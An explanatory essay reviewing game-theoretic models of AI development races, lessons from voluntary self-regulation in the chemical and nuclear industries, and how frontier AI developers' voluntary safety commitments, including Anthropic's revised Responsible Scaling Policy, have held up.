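*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. If µ is large, differences in capability matter more than skipping precautions.

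The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the hostility between teams. A disaster leaves every team with 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival with the same safety level, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when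 s = µ/(en), which is the equilibrium safety level, unless µ/(en) is above 1, in which case s = 1.

The next table applies their formulas with µ = 2 and gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
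| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility raises the danger because losing to a hated rival is worse. Extra teams usually raise it too, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from being careless. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. For example, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the probability of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

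Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also raises the danger. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its closest rival is just behind cuts safety to stay ahead. A team that knows neither has less reason to gamble. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but more information doesn't always add danger. When hostility is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

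In this model, a team that causes a disaster loses the whole prize, but teams still cut safety because losing the race is nearly as bad. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest reducing hostility between teams, for example through joint projects and shared discoveries, and encouraging teams to merge.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that danger rises with the number of competitors, although it models the choice differently. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As in the prisoner's dilemma, these firms could gain from a way to bind themselves, and the paper includes commitment devices among the policies that can help.

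The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is deliberately simple. It assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other and that the first AI decides everything. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the race is also static, so the teams cannot watch one another and coordinate over time. The percentages above are therefore useful for comparing situations, but not as forecasts.

### Slowing down to avoid a shared disaster

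*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that observe each other and can change their research speed at any time. Each firm can choose any speed from 0, which means pausing, to 1, which means racing. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means developing AI only as fast as safety knowledge advances.

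A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances. Let λ be the rate at which disasters occur once AI is ahead of safety, assumed constant for simplicity. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is below this increase, the extra growth outweighs the risk, and permanent pacing is not stable.

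If a firm's rival is certain to race, slowing down to the speed of safety would reduce the firm's profit growth by (1 − g)α and avoid the risk only until the rival caught up. Racing by both firms is therefore stable as long as λ is no higher than (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits on λ are 0.5 and 1. Only racing is stable when λ is below 0.5. When λ is above 1, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

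Between the limits, pacing and racing are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader with a small advantage can pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are better off than if they had raced. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its advantage for a short period of safety and would have done slightly better to race from the start. Firms in this range need confidence in each other more than they need a reward, which is one reason to make pledges conditional on what rivals do.

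Secrecy makes that confidence harder to sustain. A firm whose progress stays hidden until it deploys a model can speed up and build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing may therefore last only if the delay before deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the period of secrecy.

This need not contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they learn whether a rival has abandoned restraint, and can respond in other ways. So a scheme would do best to reveal whether members are keeping the rules, without revealing more than necessary about how close they are to overtaking one another.

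Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on the disaster ruining both firms. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals but left the developers in business would give them much less reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also count only the firms' profits, so a risk that is low enough for firms to race might still be far too high for everyone else.

### Commitments that developers may refuse

Punishing every developer that takes risks can also be a mistake, because some risks are worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares such punishment with commitments that developers are free to refuse. In its model, two developers compete over many rounds. A careful developer pays a cost each round and advances one step, while a careless one pays nothing and advances s steps (s > 1). They share a small income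 each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. A careless winner has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

The model is evolutionary, which means that successful behaviour spreads by imitation. Han and colleagues imagined a population of 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. The long-run results depend on p, and Han and colleagues usually set s to 1.5:

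- If p is below about 33%, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones, because they finish one and a half times as fast. Carelessness spreads.
- If p is between about 33% and 78%, two careful developers would earn more. Carelessness still spreads, because a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize.
- If p is above about 78%, carelessness is so risky that careful behaviour spreads without help.

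The general limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). A regulator needs to intervene only in the middle range, but it may not know which range a new technology is in. Punishing all carelessness may stop developers in the low range from taking risks that would have turned out well.

Han and colleagues therefore let developers offer to commit to safety before each race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that breaks it is slowed down as a penalty, while one that openly refuses to commit is free to take risks. In one version the betrayed partner imposes the penalty, which also slows the partner somewhat. In another, an outside institution imposes it.

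When the risk p was low, developers that openly refused to commit became the most common type, so beneficial risk-taking survived. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common developers committed, kept their word and punished partners that did not. At higher risk, developers that were careful without any commitment prevailed. Weak punishment worked less well, and some developers then promised safety and cheated, as members did in the example with R = 35 and no penalty.

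In this model, the reward for joining, R, comes from how other developers behave, not from a government. Most developers that are willing to commit will be careful only with a partner that also commits, so a developer that refuses usually meets a careless rival. A developer that commits gains a careful partner, and this benefit serves as R. The benefit disappears if the developer expects its rivals to be careful whatever it does.

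In the model, developers also detect every breach, so p is 1 in terms of the earlier example. Secret training runs would make real breaches much harder to detect. Imitation among 100 developers also poorly describes an industry with a handful of leading companies, which may not survive a catastrophe long enough to learn from it. Han and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold for races with more than two developers but did not model commitments among larger groups.

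A more serious problem is that the model counts only the developers' payoffs. When Han and colleagues call carelessness beneficial at low risk, they leave out harm to outsiders. The developers in the first example also did better when both skipped the checks, getting 95 rather than 90, even though outsiders lost 90. The freedom to refuse a commitment is therefore attractive where a failure mainly hurts the company that took the risk, but much harder to defend where a failure could hurt millions of other people.

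People do not always respond to risk as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played a similar race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the chance of a setback if the player won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

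The 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly in how careful they were, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to make them less careful. The evidence for these last two patterns is weaker because Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned those analyses in advance. If companies behave similarly, raising the loss that a developer bears may achieve less than the payoff example implies, while visible restraint by a rival may achieve more. However, companies may behave differently, because their boards have lawyers, investors and months to decide, and the participants did not.

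*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that most models in this field also assume that one winner takes all. It adds that researchers still need to study how users' trust and public scandals change developers' incentives. In late 2026 several frontier developers were selling competing AI systems. A company that expects to share a market for years gains less from finishing first and has more to lose from a scandal, so models that assume a single winner may overstate the pressure to cut safety.

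### Developers' own wish to build safely

These calculations all leave out the possibility that the people who build AI want it to be safe. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes extrinsic measures from intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures, such as laws and financial incentives, push developers towards safe designs that they may not want. Intrinsic measures encourage developers to want such designs. For example, a profession can make carelessness shameful, or a respected researcher can explain a risk to colleagues who would ignore an outsider.

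Some employees of frontier developers already want this. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of these companies, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Signing requires little sacrifice, so the statement doesn't show how much profit a company would give up for safety. But concerned employees can also resign or refuse to work on a project, which is costly for the company.

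If the people who run a developer in the payoff example value doing the checks at 15, skipping the checks gains them 20 instead of 35, and the reward needed for joining also falls by 15. A scheme's organisers could therefore offer less to developers with stronger motives of their own for doing the checks, if they could identify those developers.

Outside pressure can strengthen or weaken such motives. Baum observes that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although officials rarely enforce them. But some people believe a constitutional ban on burning the American flag would lead to more flag burning, because it would turn the act into a protest against the ban. Suppose a new safety rule carries an expected penalty of 10. If the developer's motive remains at 15, the gain from skipping falls from 20 to 10. If its staff resent the rule so much that the motive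 disappears, the gain rises to 25, so the rule makes skipping more attractive than before.

Baum took examples from other fields because there was little research on how to motivate AI developers, and the flag example is only a conjecture. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) provides more systematic evidence from American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

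The finding about threats fits the idea that pressure can weaken a company's own motives. But regulators do not threaten facilities at random, so part of the difference may come from which facilities they chose to threaten. The finding also does not show that penalties are useless. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* quotes a comment on the research that "big sticks lead to better compliance", and Short and Toffel themselves conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

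Close observation has fewer drawbacks than threats. It raises the chance of detecting a breach, and it assures careful companies that someone is watching their competitors too. Groups outside government can also do the observing. Short told Ruvinsky that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs", although a training run inside a data centre is harder for outsiders to see than smoke from a factory.

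Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves. If AI developers are similar, a scheme that relies on goodwill will work worst with the companies whose safety checks most need improving.

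## How voluntary safety rules have worked in other industries

The American chemical industry relied on goodwill for more than a decade, and economists could check the results because factories had to report their toxic emissions to the government. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to improve its reputation alone. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, responded by requiring every member to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

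### Responsible Care and adverse selection

The programme had over 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet the duty to reduce waste by redesigning its production line or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the programme's requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited the penalties the association could impose.

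King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Large and well-known firms were more likely to belong to the scheme, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But firms that polluted more than others in their branch were also more likely to belong. Economists would expect this from adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the least desirable members because its organizers cannot tell them apart from the rest or keep them out. Heavy polluters have more to fear from lawsuits and campaigners, so they benefit more from the reassurance that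 membership gives the public. If the scheme has no sanctions, they can get that benefit without paying for cleaner equipment.

King and Lenox found no sign that adverse selection then got worse, as it can in theory when the badge loses its value and clean firms leave. Firms that joined or left between 1991 and 1996 resembled the existing members. The original pattern also has more innocent explanations. Heavy polluters had the most to learn from other members, and members may have reported their emissions more accurately.

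Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to other facilities of their size and type. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test depends on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were improving. However, they improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster.

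Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more thoroughly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. If the firms that join are those that find it hardest to cut pollution, a simple comparison makes the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for influences on a firm's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant studied. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but the pressure itself would not make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

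Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that a firm does not apply what it learns about cutting pollution at one plant to its others. In the working paper, which covered 2,735 plants, most tests found no average change in pollution per employee, and a few found an increase of 7–9%. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

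Self-regulation seems to have done better at preventing accidents than at reducing toxic emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined its effect on accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own factory and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours.

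The industry eventually accepted outside checks. In 2002 its representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report said his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme. If so, the industry acted on unwelcome advice, although it took several years.

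### Nuclear operators and their institute

The nuclear industry had outside inspection much earlier. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a presidential panel, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO.

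An INPO inspection lasts five to six weeks, according to NEI Nuclear Notes (2011), an industry blog. Inspectors spend two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week reviewing their findings. Many of them are engineers on loan from other plants. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists the reasons for its success in slides for a talk at Stanford. The reasons include numerical grades for plants, briefings for chief executives, pressure from the rest of the industry and an effect on insurance rates.

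The link to insurance gives operators a strong reason to join INPO. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from a major accident at any plant exceed that plant's private insurance, every operator must help pay the rest. Reddy, writing about liability for AI, argues that this gives each operator a financial stake in the safety of all the others. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, adds that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure.

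Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, calls the industry's success at self-regulation surprising. Rees does not attribute it to goodwill alone. King and Lenox quote his description of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its assessments confidential, but by 2000 it had twice shown one to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

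The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979, but it is hard to say how much of the credit INPO deserves. All the operators joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as economists did for the chemical industry. Government rules also changed after the accident. The regulator may also have been less formidable than Rees suggests. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, concluded after a two-year investigation that the NRC had let significant safety problems continue for years.

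INPO membership may not stay universal. Several nuclear startups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. E&E News reports that INPO's founders assumed an accident at one plant could ruin every nuclear company. On that assumption, a startup that stays out exposes members to the risk of an accident at a plant they cannot inspect.

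### Lighter inspection as a reward

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, compared with 1988. It called the programme 33/50. The agency eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Each had to submit a plan, but nobody could enforce it.

Few members of the public knew which firms had joined, so a better reputation probably wasn't the main attraction. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, suspected that firms joined to get less attention from regulators. In data on 325 firms, a recent enforcement action raised the probability of joining by about 12 percentage points. Firms were also more likely to join if they had received more inspections, but not if they sold directly to consumers.

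The EPA had said it would not treat participants more leniently. But Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had cut a facility's chance of being inspected in a given year by 26%, and its chance of facing an enforcement action by 44%. These estimates account for the facility's past pollution and other characteristics, so they do not merely reflect that members had become cleaner.

Researchers disagree about whether the public got anything in return, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe both sides as arguing with equal conviction. Innes and Sam credit the programme with cumulative reductions of over 45% of participants' 1990 emissions. They also found that 70–85% of the effect came in the first year, which suggests that firms made the easiest cuts and then slowed down. An earlier study estimated the effect at below 19%, and another found none after allowing for changes over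 time that affected all firms.

Lighter inspection is a risky reward because it makes cheating harder to detect. In the earlier payoff example with a reward of 35, suppose inspectors catch half of all breaches. If they caught 26% fewer, the penalty needed to keep members honest would rise from 35 to about 60.

A regulator can reduce this risk by choosing carefully whom to reward. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short studied facilities that promised to find and report their own violations. These facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and regulators inspected them less closely. But the evidence for both effects was strong only for facilities with clean records. This matches their later finding that facilities with poor compliance records are less likely to keep such promises, and it suggests that companies should have to earn lighter inspection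 through good past conduct.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

The three schemes differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | 33/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Weak |
| Members | About 180 firms | Every nuclear utility | 1,294 firms |
| Outside inspection of the scheme's rules | None required | Five to six weeks per inspection | None, though firms reported emissions |
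| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Poor grades, costlier insurance, referral to the regulator | None |
| Regulator in reserve | Not tied to the codes | Could shut a plant | Ran the scheme, but could not enforce pledges |
| Result | No faster fall in pollution | No comparable accident since, but no comparison group | Disputed |

Three cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since INPO met every condition. King and Lenox suggest that sanctions from "informed outsiders" may be essential. These outsiders need to be independent enough to be fair and have enough access to know what is going on.

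Frontier AI shares one of INPO's advantages, which is that it has few companies. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. It is harder for a company to escape notice among five members than among 180. But an American scheme would not bind developers in China, and one company's absence matters more when there are so few.

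AI developers only partly share a reputation. A nuclear accident may turn the public against every reactor, but a scandal at one AI developer may benefit its rivals by sending them its customers. Even a strong shared reputation can lead an industry to spend money on its image instead of safety. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by improving public perception without solving the underlying problem.

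Fierce rivalry between AI developers would also make INPO's methods hard to copy. Regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, so one utility lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its systems for two weeks might reveal research worth billions. An independent body could employ permanent inspectors instead, but they might lack the recent practical experience that INPO gets from borrowed engineers.

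A bigger difficulty is deciding what inspectors should measure. Economists could judge Responsible Care because factories reported emissions in pounds. No such unit exists for the chance that an AI model will escape its operators' control. A company can also do well on a convenient measure while the main danger grows. The oil company BP said its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, yet an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and another killed 11 in 2010 on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission on the spill writes in *Changing Business as Usual* that BP had concentrated on accidents to individual workers, such as slips and sprains, and neglected the hazards that cause explosions.

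Outside reviewers can miss the danger too. About five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, reviewers hired by the rig's owner, Transocean, rated it "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. But they also found that 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Inspectors of AI developers could ask employees the same question without waiting for agreement on how to test models. King also recommends that schemes include a forum for changing their rules, which would be particularly useful while testing methods are still improving.

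Self-regulation by AI developers would also need penalties serious enough to influence them. RAND's possible models for AI security include an industry-led consortium that certifies compliant firms. Losing certification would matter only if customers, insurers or governments cared about it. INPO could refer a plant to a regulator with the power to close it, whereas the American government still relies mainly on voluntary arrangements with frontier developers. The oil spill commission supported an industry body modelled on INPO, but found that the industry would not reduce its risks adequately without effective government oversight.

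Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue from the history of aviation and nuclear power that voluntary initiatives can make good use of companies' expertise and resources. But the nuclear and chemical industries created their schemes after accidents that they survived, and the chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, then took 16 years to require independent certification of every member. If the first major AI failure were catastrophic, the industry would have no such chance to correct its rules.

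Developers would therefore have to learn from smaller failures, such as the break-ins during security tests in 2026. INPO gives its members lessons from operating data collected around the world. An AI body could share lessons from near misses in the same way, but it would probably have to keep some details confidential, because rivals could use a developer's frank report to win customers.

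## How AI developers' voluntary commitments have held up

AI developers made their first joint safety promises before their industry had suffered an accident like Bhopal or Three Mile Island. They have since made promises to two American presidents and to governments meeting in Seoul, and have helped write principles at the invitation of King Charles. No inspectors visit them for weeks at a time, as INPO's inspectors do at nuclear reactors, so outsiders judge compliance mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

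### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models before release to find dangerous flaws, which the industry calls red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
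- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals these can run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study harm to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

The promises were non-binding and covered only future models more powerful than any then available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* noted at the time.

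The White House set up no way to check compliance, so four researchers checked it themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

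The average score was 53%, or 16 questions out of 30. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

| Part of a commitment | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | 15 |
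| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every type of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

A company could meet the promises at the top of the table with a document or a membership. All 16 got credit for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Companies also describe what their models can do in order to attract customers, so they would probably have done it without a promise. But no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would be cheap, so cost doesn't explain all the scores.

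The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies hardly develop models, and others may protect their weights well but say little for fear of helping thieves. But secrecy is only a partial excuse, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three measures. The next weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, at 34%. Companies have good reason to advertise such rewards, so the lack of public evidence probably means that many did not offer them for AI flaws.

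The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

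Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed companies' behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, so the industry body had attracted the better performers, whereas Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters. The first seven signatories also outscored the later ones, and the researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that future schemes specify what evidence would count as compliance and require a public report after, for example, six months.

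### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The next promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies, including xAI, China's Zhipu AI and the largest American developers, agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said they had also committed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. Each company would set its own limit on acceptable risk.

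The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so this part of the promise required nothing new of them. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in the last days before the deadline. xAI produced a draft that covered only unspecified future models, promised a final version within three months, and published it in August, about three months late. Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI had not published a framework by the summit.

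Companies that had frameworks were sometimes late in publishing the reports that outsiders need to check their compliance. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month. The companies suffered little for these lapses, but publishing on time would also have been only a small burden, which suggests that they cared more about speed than about keeping the promise.

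Outside assessors gave the frameworks poor grades. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored only 52%. The Future of Life Institute graded companies' conduct more broadly in December 2025 and gave none of them more than a C+. No company received better than a D for its plans to control AI that is smarter than people.

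Many frameworks were vague about what the developer would do if a test showed a certain result, which is all a framework needs to say. These assessors mark strictly because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and a company might reasonably reply that nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability that a model will escape control. But a developer can say how it will respond to a test result without that estimate.

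### Clauses about reckless rivals

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model without them. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others took similar ones.

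The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard does little once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose 100 criminals want a model's help to design a virus, and 90 of them would switch to a rival's unguarded model if refused. The safeguard then stops only 10, while the developer still pays for it and loses legitimate customers whose requests the safeguard wrongly blocks.

The reasoning is much weaker for models that escape their operators' control. If two developers each run a system with a 1% chance of escaping, each developer's safeguards still remove a separate risk, however careless the other developer is. A well-designed clause would therefore apply only to the particular kind of misuse that the rival's model has made easier.

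The clauses could also trigger one another. If one developer relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, a third company can cite both as a reason to relax its own. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this process, but each step can still lower the standard. The company that would profit from relaxing the rules also decides whether to relax them. To an outsider, a promise with such a clause indicates only how the company is likely to act if everyone else behaves well.

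### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic went further than its rivals in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. If a model's abilities outgrew the protections Anthropic had ready, the company promised to stop training more capable models until the protections caught up. The original policy allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless pursuit of AI. Keeping this promise could have taken Anthropic out of the race to develop more capable models for months.

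The policy did change how the company worked. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It added filters that screen conversations for requests for such help, and tightened security around the model's weights. But eight days before announcing this, Anthropic had made its security standard easier to meet by narrowing it so that it no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the relevant systems.

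On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the commitment to stop on its own whenever protections fell behind. The company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. With several developers close to the lead, they could often conclude that Anthropic was not clearly ahead. The strictest protections became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic did not promise to adopt them alone.

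Anthropic kept its existing protections against AI help with biological and chemical weapons, and promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some circumstances. The new policy requires the company to disclose more than the old one did, but to sacrifice much less.

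Anthropic's stated reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also admitted that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slower to act than it had hoped in 2023, and it thought the highest level of security was probably impossible without help from national security agencies.

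The earlier payoff example partly supports this reasoning, because a developer fares worse if it alone does the safety checks than if both it and its rival skip them. On this view, Anthropic's original mistake was to make an unconditional promise that it would have a strong reason to break.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the revision, made another argument for it, warning that rigid commitments can distort a company's judgement. If a worrying test result would force a company to stop work, its staff have a reason to read an ambiguous result as reassuring. A company that can report a danger without having to halt may report it more honestly. This argument is plausible, but it also supports giving the decision to someone outside the company whose salary does not depend on the outcome.

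Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed an early draft. He found the change understandable but took it as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He also warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that causes alarm. A more basic criticism is that Anthropic's reason was not new, since it had competitors in 2023 too. The company benefited from the reputation its promise brought for over two years, then withdrew the promise without ever having paused under it.

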